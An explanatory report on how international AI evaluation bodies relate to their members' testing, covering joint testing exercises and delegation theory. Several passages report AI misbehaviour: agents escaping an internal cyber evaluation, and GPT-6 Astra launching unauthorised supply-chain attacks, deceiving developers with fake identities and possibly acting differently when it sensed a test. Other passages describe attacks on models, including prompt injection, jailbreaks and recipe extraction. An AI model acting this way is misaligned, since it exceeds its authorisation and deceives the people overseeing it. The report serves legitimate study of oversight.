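# How shared international AI evaluation bodies relate to their members' own testing and deployment systems

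## What is a shared AI evaluation body, and what testing do its members already do?

A shared AI evaluation body is an organisation or standing arrangement through which several governments or companies pool the testing or oversight of advanced AI models. The main example among governments is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or "the Network"), which links the AI testing offices of nine countries and the European Union. The EU's AI Office is also a shared body because it acts for 27 states, and it has legal powers over the developers of large models. Several AI companies are planning their own standards body.

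An AI evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before the developer releases the model. Many members of shared evaluation bodies already do some of this testing, and developers test their own models before anyone outside sees them. So the purpose of a shared body isn't obvious. If it repeats its members' tests, it adds little, and if it leaves all the testing to them, it may do little beyond holding meetings.

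### Developers, institutes and the bodies between them

Testing happens at three levels, and the first is the developer's own. A company such as OpenAI tests a model during and after training, then decides whether to release it. It knows more about the model than an outsider can, because it has the model itself, the training data and records of how its staff have used the model.

A national institute is a government's own AI evaluation body. The two that matter most for pre-deployment testing are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until October 2026. Both depend on voluntary agreements with developers. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).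 Developers often supply a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed, because attackers sometimes get around safeguards and evaluators want to know what the model could do without them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one example of this work. In July 2025, the US team attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. The team found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a hijacking attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

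UK AISI does similar work and publishes more of it. In December 2025 it released a report on two years of testing, which the British government announced in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. According to the report, the institute's staff needed minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models, and several hours with a later one. The government said it did not intend the report as policy advice. The British and American institutes can measure models, report the results and tell a developer that a model looks dangerous, but they do not issue licences that they could refuse.

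A shared body operates at a level above the institutes or, like the Network, connects them. The Network deals mainly with other testers and their methods, and much less with particular models approaching public release.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the public

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its path to release is unusually well documented.

OpenAI first tested Astra itself. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, had disclosed a breach by AI agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI tightened its controls in response. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it introduced alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that could block a model from internal use. Astra then went through a period of restricted use before becoming more widely available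 to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI also ran some security tests with an outside company, Gray Swan.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set the threshold, made the assessment, chose the extra safeguards and released the model.

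UK AISI also tested Astra before release, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off. Help Net Security had reported the findings by the end of September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In a simulation, without the institute's authorization, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, posted comments disputing accurate security reviews, and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It completed a supply chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

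The developer, OpenAI, ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order on roughly the same trait. It reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Both results can be right, because coding tasks from inside a company differ from a hacking exercise with the filters off. The institute also warned that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Astra often requested permission before attacking, which the older models never did, though it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. Still, anyone relying on OpenAI's headline results would have missed something important about how the model behaves under the institute's test conditions. This seems a good case for having a tester outside the company,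 but it leaves open whether anyone needs a further body above the testers.

The public saw these results at different times. OpenAI published its own on release day and revised them several times in September, once to correct scores from a misconfigured medical test. The UK findings drew coverage weeks after the first customers had the model. The institute's findings on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went to the Prime Minister first and came out two weeks after launch, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network on all 12 attempts. The institute had spent five months building the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

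American arrangements are more private. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, companies may volunteer their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the order expressly creates no licence or preclearance requirement. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms cover the testing, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it.

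OpenAI kept control of the release decision throughout, and it also decides whether to hold a model back. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the company suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over worries about safeguards. The Network's founding documents give it no role in these decisions.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The first of those documents is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. They declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and listed steps that their cooperation "may include", such as jointly creating evaluations, monitoring AI harms and incidents, and setting up shared technical resources.

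The institutes launched the Network six months later, on 21 November 2024, in San Francisco. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya became a member although it had not joined the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had joined the statement but did not become separate members. Members did not need a working institute to join. Australia's government announced its institute only in November 2025, a year after the country joined.

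The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), which is about a page long, sets out the members' plans. It lists four areas of work, each with qualifications.

| Area | What the members plan to do | Qualifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results | "as appropriate" |
| Testing | Work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint testing exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations | "as appropriate" |
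| Guidance | Facilitate shared approaches, such as ways of interpreting tests | "where appropriate" |
| Inclusion | Engage countries at all levels of development, and share information and technical tools | "where appropriate" |

Every area has an escape clause, and the members named nobody to judge what is appropriate, so in practice each member judges for itself. An institute that finds something alarming in a model has no duty under this text to tell the other nine members.

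The phrase "in line with our mandates", which introduces all four areas, matters more because it limits the Network to what its members' separate mandates allow them to do together. A mandate is the set of tasks and powers a body has received, in law or by agreement. The Network gets no mandate of its own, so if one government narrows its institute's mandate, the members can do less together, even without a vote in the Network or a change to the text.

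The wording has an innocent explanation, though its effect is the same whatever the motive. Technical offices cannot sign away powers that their governments never gave them, and a firmer text might have kept several of them from joining.

On the public record, the Network has no resources or powers except those its members lend it. Its mission statement describes "a forum" and mentions no staff, budget, computing power or legal powers. Shared technical resources and the monitoring of incidents were on the Seoul list but had dropped out by November. Members could have funded a secretariat by a side arrangement, but the later record also suggests that the Network has no resources of its own. In December 2025 the UK became Network Coordinator, a role that the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes as helping to shape the members'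 efforts. UK AISI publishes the Network's news on its own website, and Singapore's institute hosts its guidance. Members also fund their own institutes. Canada has given its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia has given its own A$29.9 million over four.

### Members with new names and new tasks

The Network works within its members' mandates, so changes to those mandates affect it directly. The two most prominent institutes changed direction in 2025.

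Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would leave aside questions such as algorithmic bias and free speech. The institute kept testing models before release.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute took its present name in October 2026, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its tasks under that name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards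 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. These include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and representing US interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

That last task could well make it harder for a network of governments to jointly find an American model unsafe, if regulators elsewhere might act on the finding. It needn't make it harder for them to agree on how to score a benchmark.

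The US institute also has limited funding and independence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the new executive order, though it continued testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The institute has still published some work. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and the institute has since released draft guidance for public comment.

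The Network changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It had been called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which no longer matched the names of its British and American members. All ten members stayed after the change, which the UK government attributed to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

### What the Network wrote in 2026

Two documents followed. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which the Network's members agreed and five questions they had not settled. The agreed points are sensible and not very contentious. For instance, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check transcripts for faults, and consider different languages and cultures. The open questions are more revealing,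 and one of them is what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. This is a major gap because the Network exists partly to share results.

In July the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guide, *Best Practice*, for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who are neither the developer nor its customer. In the guide, the evaluator first defines the capability to measure, then surveys existing benchmarks and rejects those too easy to separate strong models. The next step is the protocol, which should always score every model the same way but may vary prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability has to adjust the prompts and settings.

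The guide covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents, and "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. UK AISI's work on Astra measured how often an agent would launch unsanctioned attacks, so it is excluded as both an agent test and a propensity test, although much of the advice also applies to agents, according to the guide. The guide also leaves out how to interpret results, which was the mission statement's only example of shared guidance.

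Members did much of the related work separately. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritize when resources are short. The guide builds on a document from NIST, one member's parent agency, which had already written much of the groundwork. The Network plans to work on AI agents next.

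### When a mandate is distinct

As a workable test, a shared body has a distinct mandate if it can do something that no member could do alone or would do unprompted.

The first condition is that no member could do the work alone. UK AISI tested Astra by itself, so a shared body that repeated the test would not qualify. Agreeing on a common scoring method would, because one institute can publish a method but cannot make nine others use it, and without common scoring their results are hard to compare. The condition is hard to meet because it depends on what the strongest institute can do. Pooled tools may be very useful to an institute as small as Japan's, which had about 23 staff in 2024, but if Britain could provide them alone, they do not give the Network a distinct mandate.

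The second condition concerns motive. A government may be able to test its own country's leading model and publish the results but prefer not to. A shared body that could start such a test, or publish over a member's objection, would add something even if its equipment were no better than its members'. This is harder for outsiders to confirm, because they would need a case where a member held back and the shared body went ahead.

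The July guide partly meets the first condition, because ten members agreed on common methods, though only as recommendations. The mission statement does little to help the Network meet the second condition. Any member that would rather not test or share can decide that doing so is inappropriate and still comply with the terms it accepted in San Francisco.

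## Who designs and runs the Network's joint tests?

The Singapore and UK institutes do most of the work of designing and running the Network's joint tests, in which several members plan and carry out an evaluation together. The Network has published three of these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published reports to record what each member did, and found that these two institutes led and ran models in all three. The other members translated prompts, scored answers, wrote tasks or ran extra tests.

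The joint tests are the best evidence of what the members do together, because most of the Network's other output is text that the members have agreed on. The organisers cared more about testing methods than about the models' results. No model awaiting release appears in the reports.

### One model, three scores

The first exercise was a pilot, timed for the Network's launch. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. GSM8K contains school maths problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, and MMMLU covers fourteen languages. The members knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but they wanted practice at running a test together.

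The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that three teams got different scores when they tested the same model on GSM8K, although all three gave it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. When the teams shared their code and logs, they traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their software extracted the final answer from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

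The SQuAD2.0 results differed because the teams prompted the model differently, which debugging could not fix. The American team tuned detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7 on F1, a measure that combines precision and completeness. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore, where the team supplied four examples, and 73.3 in Britain, where the team supplied none. All three scores are fair measurements, but if a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the US.

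Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. The team had written its worked examples in English even for questions in other languages, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which had a multilingual strand and a cybersecurity strand. The UK led the cybersecurity work, and France contributed its own benchmark. The Network released the first results in Paris in February 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

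*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the multilingual strand. Singapore chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and tested them in English and nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Members produced over 6,000 translations of the 699 English prompts, although some languages got only part of the set.

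Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing platform. It then sent the responses to the other institutes with a scoring guide, and their reviewers judged whether each response was acceptable. A third AI model scored the same responses. Japan and Australia also ran the tests themselves, in Japanese and Mandarin, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

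On average, the reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But both models handled privacy worse in English than in several other languages.

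Some answers were acceptable only because the model had failed to understand the question. In French, a model misread a coded question on a topic it had been instructed to avoid, and harmlessly answered a different question. The reviewer could mark some Telugu responses safe because they were so garbled. The Telugu responses are therefore poor evidence that the safeguards would work in a model with better Telugu.

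### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Singapore led one of its two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity.

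For the fraud and leakage strand, the members assembled 156 tasks and translated them from English into eight other languages. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not defraud anyone. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake identity, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money, and the agent had to avoid following it. In a last group, an innocent request carried a less obvious risk. For example, a user might ask the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

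The larger of the two agents passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These low pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed a task if it was innocent and the agent couldn't complete it. This happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English.

An agent could also score higher on safety because it was less capable. Canada's reviewers found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and they suspected that the agents were just worse at following instructions in Farsi. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. France's team concluded that a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that evaluators should report each type of task separately.

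In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on hacking puzzles, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. With standard settings, the models succeeded in 57% and 68% of attempts on an easier benchmark, InterCode, and 8% and 11% on a harder one, Cybench. When the teams doubled the amount of text an agent could process, the results barely changed. Removing a single tool also made almost no difference, because the agents found ways to work without it.

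Faults in the tests mattered more than several of these settings. A keyword search of the InterCode records found signs of a technical problem in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle's instructions named the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. In the report's detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the teams made its output more random and Model F was unaffected, but the closing findings reverse the two models.

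### How often the automated scorers disagreed with people

Scoring thousands of answers by hand in ten languages is slow, so evaluators would like an AI model to do it. Both later exercises measured how often automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers. The agentic exercise used two automated scorers, a large closed model and a smaller open one.

| Language | Multilingual exercise | Agentic exercise, larger scorer | Agentic exercise, smaller scorer |
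| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 5% or less | 12% fraud, 20% leakage | 16% fraud, 34% leakage |
| French | 8.3% | 10% fraud, 20% leakage | 14% fraud, 34% leakage |
| Korean | 6.7% | 9% fraud, 25% leakage | 16% fraud, 28% leakage |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 22% overall | 27% overall |
| Hindi | Not tested | 27% fraud, 25% leakage | 44% fraud, 52% leakage |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | 30% fraud, 45% leakage | 38% fraud, 45% leakage |
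| Telugu | 15.0% | 35–40% overall | 35–40% overall |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | 34% fraud, 52% leakage | 45% fraud, 65% leakage |
| Japanese | 18.9% | No overall figure | No overall figure |
| Cantonese, Malay | 5% or less | Not tested | Not tested |

The Mandarin figures for the agentic exercise need some care. Seah and colleagues name Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili as the worst languages across most types of task, but Australia's section on Mandarin gives higher rates. Australia's team attributed part of the disagreement to cases that people could not score, often because a tool had crashed. The main calculation excludes these cases.

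A scorer can rarely disagree with reviewers and still miss many of the harmful responses. Japan's team published a full breakdown for 400 Japanese responses from one model in the multilingual exercise. The scorer and the reviewers disagreed about acceptability in 40 cases, or 10%. In all 40, the scorer accepted a response that the reviewers judged unacceptable. The reviewers found only 81 unacceptable responses in total, so the scorer missed about half of them. With the second model, it missed 19 of 30.

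The usual reason was that the model gave a warning but helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in, then mentioned possible legal and ethical issues and suggested consulting a professional. The scorer accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the rest still helped the user.

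Disagreement was much higher in the agentic exercise. Agents leave long records that are harder to judge than a single answer, and the models and tasks also differed. Reviewers' access to the automated verdicts may be another reason. According to Japan's team, reviewers in the multilingual exercise could see the verdicts while they worked, so some may have followed them. The organisers of the agentic exercise kept the verdicts off the main scoring sheet.

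### Design authority and infrastructure authority

Adan and colleagues ask which participants in an evaluation could run one on their own terms. They distinguish two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which measures to use and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

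They also distinguish two kinds of design authority. Framework authority is the power to set an evaluation's rules, and content authority is the power to add tasks, data or languages under rules set by someone else. Most Network members contributed content, and very few set the rules.

Combining design and infrastructure authority gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who holds design authority? | Who holds infrastructure authority? | Example |
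| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Lelapa AI, a South African company that built and tested its own language model |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench, an African-led benchmark that ran on credits from Google and OpenAI |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in the agentic exercise |
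| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | Kenya's institute in the agentic exercise |

Three of the four came from a study of twelve African evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025. Projects with design authority but no infrastructure of their own never achieved more than partial independence. Only two of the twelve achieved a high level of independence, and both controlled their own resources. This result follows partly from the study's definition, since Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

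They then examined the Network, most of whose members are rich, to check whether the pattern was simply a result of scarce resources in Africa. The three exercises gave 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it took part in. The US did not take part in the third.

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
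| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no recorded runs. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain this, and the way the members organised the work explains more. In the two strands that Singapore led, it ran the main tests and sent out the results for scoring, so other institutes could do a great deal of work without running the model. The pilot report names only the exercise's three leaders, so it shows no role for the other seven members.

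The coding seems to understate what Canada did. The records for Canada omit that its researchers wrote the Telugu sections of both later reports. In the agentic exercise, they also ran Granite Guardian, a small model that flags harmful requests, on the Farsi and Telugu prompts, and it flagged nearly all of them. The zero is defensible because this side test did not involve the agents under evaluation, but Canada's team was evidently able to run a model.

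### Kenya's ten tasks

Kenya's part grew between the two later exercises. In the first, its institute scored the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them. In the second, the agentic exercise, it wrote ten new fraud tasks and the simulated tools they needed. Kenyan staff also translated tasks into Kiswahili, scored the results and helped analyse the hacking records. France supplied 13 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark. Singapore ran all the tasks on Moonshot. It also provided the scoring guides and led the analysis.

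The new tasks were useful because they exposed differences between the English and Telugu results. One told the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and get a customer to change their mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English, but Canada's reviewers found that both complied in Telugu. Another Kenyan task told the agent to pose as a sales agent and give a customer a payment code to dial. Both agents complied in both languages, but the smaller automated scorer marked this as a failure in English and a pass in Telugu.

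Kenya's team had less say over the scoring. The two automated scorers' scores differed from those of the team's reviewers on 38% and 42% of the Swahili results. In response, the team recommended training the scorers on languages such as Swahili and investing in more fluent reviewers.

France's institute also objected to the scoring, and could do more about it. Under the instructions, the scorer had to work out the type of each task, although the organisers already knew it. France rewrote the instructions and ran the whole benchmark again on a model it hosted itself. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the exercise's design without leading it, Australia, France and South Korea ran models, while Kenya has no recorded run.

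"Extractive collaboration" is a harsh term for Kenya's position, because Kenyan researchers co-authored both reports and got a risk from their own region into an international test. They may also have preferred to leave the computing to Singapore. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so "none recorded" may reflect a gap in the reporting. Three researchers agreed on the coding by discussion and did not publish a measure of how often they had disagreed. Kenya's two exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the Network data are not an independent check on the African findings.

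Adan and colleagues also found no sign that Kenya had a right to repeat either exercise. This seems a weak objection to the multilingual exercise, because both models were open-weight and the prompts are in a public repository. Kenya needed computing power more than permission to repeat it. The objection is stronger for the agentic exercise, where one of the two agents was a closed model that the report does not name.

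They also point out that the automated scorers in the agentic exercise did worst on the languages of participants with the least control, though they don't claim that one caused the other. The multilingual exercise doesn't fit this pattern. Disagreement was highest for Japanese, although Japan had co-led the exercise and run its own tests, while disagreement for Kiswahili was 5% or less.

### The American absence

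The US helped to lead the pilot, but its involvement then declined. Vij and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the multilingual strand. Adan and colleagues credit it only with some input on the cybersecurity analysis, and they rate the evidence for this as low. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third exercise, and the US is not one of them.

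The American absence doesn't establish that the US withdrew from joint testing. Neither of the later reports announces a withdrawal or gives a reason for the absence. The US also remained a member of the Network. Adan and colleagues still count it among the ten members, and the Network held its December 2025 meeting in San Diego.

The American institute may have skipped the third exercise, which was optional, because it was being reorganised. The Korea AI Safety Institute had planned the exercise for April to July 2025, and the American institute received its new name and priorities in June. This is a guess based on the timing, and a political decision to stay away would look the same from outside.

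The US did contribute indirectly, because the members who ran Cybench used a version that the American institute had built and published. Adan and colleagues looked for a fourth published exercise up to October 2026 and found none, so it is unknown whether the institute's staff would join another.

### What joint testing added

The pilot exposed an error that separate work probably would have missed. Singapore's team had no obvious reason to doubt its 89.9% until two other teams got higher scores on the same test and shared their code. Two institutes with a good working relationship could have found the same error, so this benefit of joint testing doesn't require ten members.

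The language work gained more from a wide membership. Singapore could have paid for translations, but it would have been less likely to think of a Safaricom scam, or to notice that the scam worked in Telugu. That finding came from a Kenyan task, a Singaporean test run and Canadian reviewers, and it is the best example in the three exercises of a result no member was likely to reach alone.

The exercises put little pressure on anyone. There is no sign that the Network tested a model over a member's objection or published anything a member wanted to keep private. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were all public before the tests began, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. The agentic report does not name any of its models, and the multilingual report names two without identifying which was less safe. Withholding these details may have made it easier for members to take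 part, but it also meant that no developer had to answer for a poor result.

The work also depends heavily on two members. Singapore's institute owns Moonshot and Britain's owns Inspect, the two main testing platforms. If either institute lost interest or funding, the other members would have to take over its share of the work.

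## How can delegation erode a shared body's mandate?

Members of a shared body delegate up when they give it a job, such as testing models for all of them. The body delegates back when it gives a job to a member or a contractor. Both can save a lot of work. But a body that delegates back too much may end up doing nothing that its members weren't already doing, and members can take back any job they delegated up.

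### Principals, agents and orchestrators

Political scientists usually study delegation with principal-agent theory, which came from economics. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues applied it to international organisations in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006). A principal grants authority and can revoke it, and an agent uses that authority on the principal's behalf. The power to remove someone is not enough to make a body that person's principal. The US Congress can impeach a president, but it is the president's principal only where it has granted authority that it can later withdraw, such as the authority to design environmental regulations.

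Agents sometimes act independently in ways their principals don't want, which Hawkins and colleagues call "agency slack". It can take the form of shirking, where an agent makes too little effort, or slippage, where it shifts policy towards its own preferences. Principals can reduce slack by screening, monitoring and punishing agents, but this takes effort and resources.

An agent can have discretion without much autonomy. Discretion is the freedom a principal deliberately gives an agent to choose its methods, and autonomy is the freedom the agent has left once all the controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit, but Hawkins and colleagues argue that they had little autonomy because the US and other Security Council members kept pressing them for specific results. An AI evaluation body could end up in the same position if its charter let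 it choose any test but its largest funder could punish it for the results.

By these definitions, governments have delegated very little to the Network. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish delegation from ordinary cooperation, in which states agree on a policy and carry it out themselves, and most of what the Network does is cooperation. The EU's AI Office, which has legal powers, is a clearer case of delegation.

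A shared AI body could fail by doing exactly what its members want and never checking them. Much of the public argument about international organisations concerns almost the opposite problem, agents that escape their principals' control. A body that never checked its members wouldn't count as a case of agency slack, since no principal would object, but it would still be a loss for anyone who had relied on it for a second opinion, such as a small member with no testers of its own.

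When a shared body delegates work back to a member, the body becomes the principal and the member its agent. But the member is still one of the body's principals, and the body probably can't dismiss it. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) argue in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* that a principal loses hard control over an agent it can't replace. Governments rarely cancel weapons contracts despite delays and cost overruns, because changing supplier is expensive and embarrassing. A shared body would have a similar problem if only two of its members could run its large tests.

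Abbott and colleagues call the softer alternative orchestration. An orchestrator looks for an intermediary that already shares its goals, then offers support such as money, guidance or a public endorsement. The intermediary takes part voluntarily and can stop. International organisations with narrow mandates, little money and close supervision by their members often have no other option. The Network's joint tests look a lot like orchestration because the lead institutes supply platforms and scoring guides to volunteers.

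The usual worry about delegation is that the agent can do the job but doesn't want to, while the intermediaries used in orchestration are more likely to be willing but unable. Volunteers may also lose interest and limit themselves to symbolic gestures. In defence of orchestration, Abbott and colleagues point out that where delegation isn't possible, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all. The case studies in *International Organizations as Orchestrators*, a book they edited, suggest that states often welcome orchestration because it doesn't create strong institutions. If so, governments may have joined the Network partly because it is weak.

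### The case for delegating

A shared body that did all its own testing would be expensive. Britain has put £360 million into UK AISI, which has roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Those employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and a shared body would need the same kind of people. It might well have to hire them away from its members, which would weaken the members without adding many testers worldwide.

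Even well-funded evaluators have to choose what to test. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute recommends first asking which decision a test would inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. By that approach, repeating a member's competent test would rarely be the best use of a shared body's money.

Members also know things that a central office doesn't, as Kenya's Safaricom task showed. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* makes a similar argument for India, which has no dedicated organisation to test whether models suit Indian languages and users. It adds that the armed forces need tests they can trust before they use AI for anything from payroll to targeting. Few governments would let an international body run those military tests.

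Secrecy is another reason to leave some tests with one member, since every extra government with a copy of the test material makes a leak more likely. Testing whether a model will help make anthrax requires someone to judge whether its recipe would work, and the test records are themselves dangerous. UK AISI's staff got such a recipe out of a chatbot by sending it thousands of automated prompts, and the reporters who watched agreed not to name the chatbot. Canada's institute generally favours openness but would withhold chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test data, along with methods for breaking safeguards. Keeping test questions private also reduces the chance that developers will train models on them and so inflate the scores.

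Finally, delegation can reduce duplicated work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that national institutes could specialise, with one studying the inner workings of models and another studying whether models help people acquire biological skills. Companies would also prefer some harmonisation between institutes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) already counts thirty provisions that require a national authority to evaluate AI. If each authority develops its own methods, their results will be hard to compare. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* describes this problem among governments, companies and researchers today.

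These are good reasons to let members run most tests, but weaker reasons to let them judge whether their own tests were good enough. Abbott and colleagues argue that hard control by a principal defeats the purpose when a task depends on independence. Countries accept nuclear inspectors, for example, only if the inspectors don't appear to work for a particular state. Checking a member's results also depends on independence, and a shared body can lose its ability to do it in at least five ways.

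### Accepting members' results

A body is more likely to stop testing gradually than by a single decision. Suppose it begins by repeating every test its members report. The results mostly agree, so repeating them looks wasteful, and the staff start reading the reports instead. The computing budget shrinks because nobody is using it, and the people who ran the tests find other jobs. When a member later submits a doubtful report, nobody at the body can check it.

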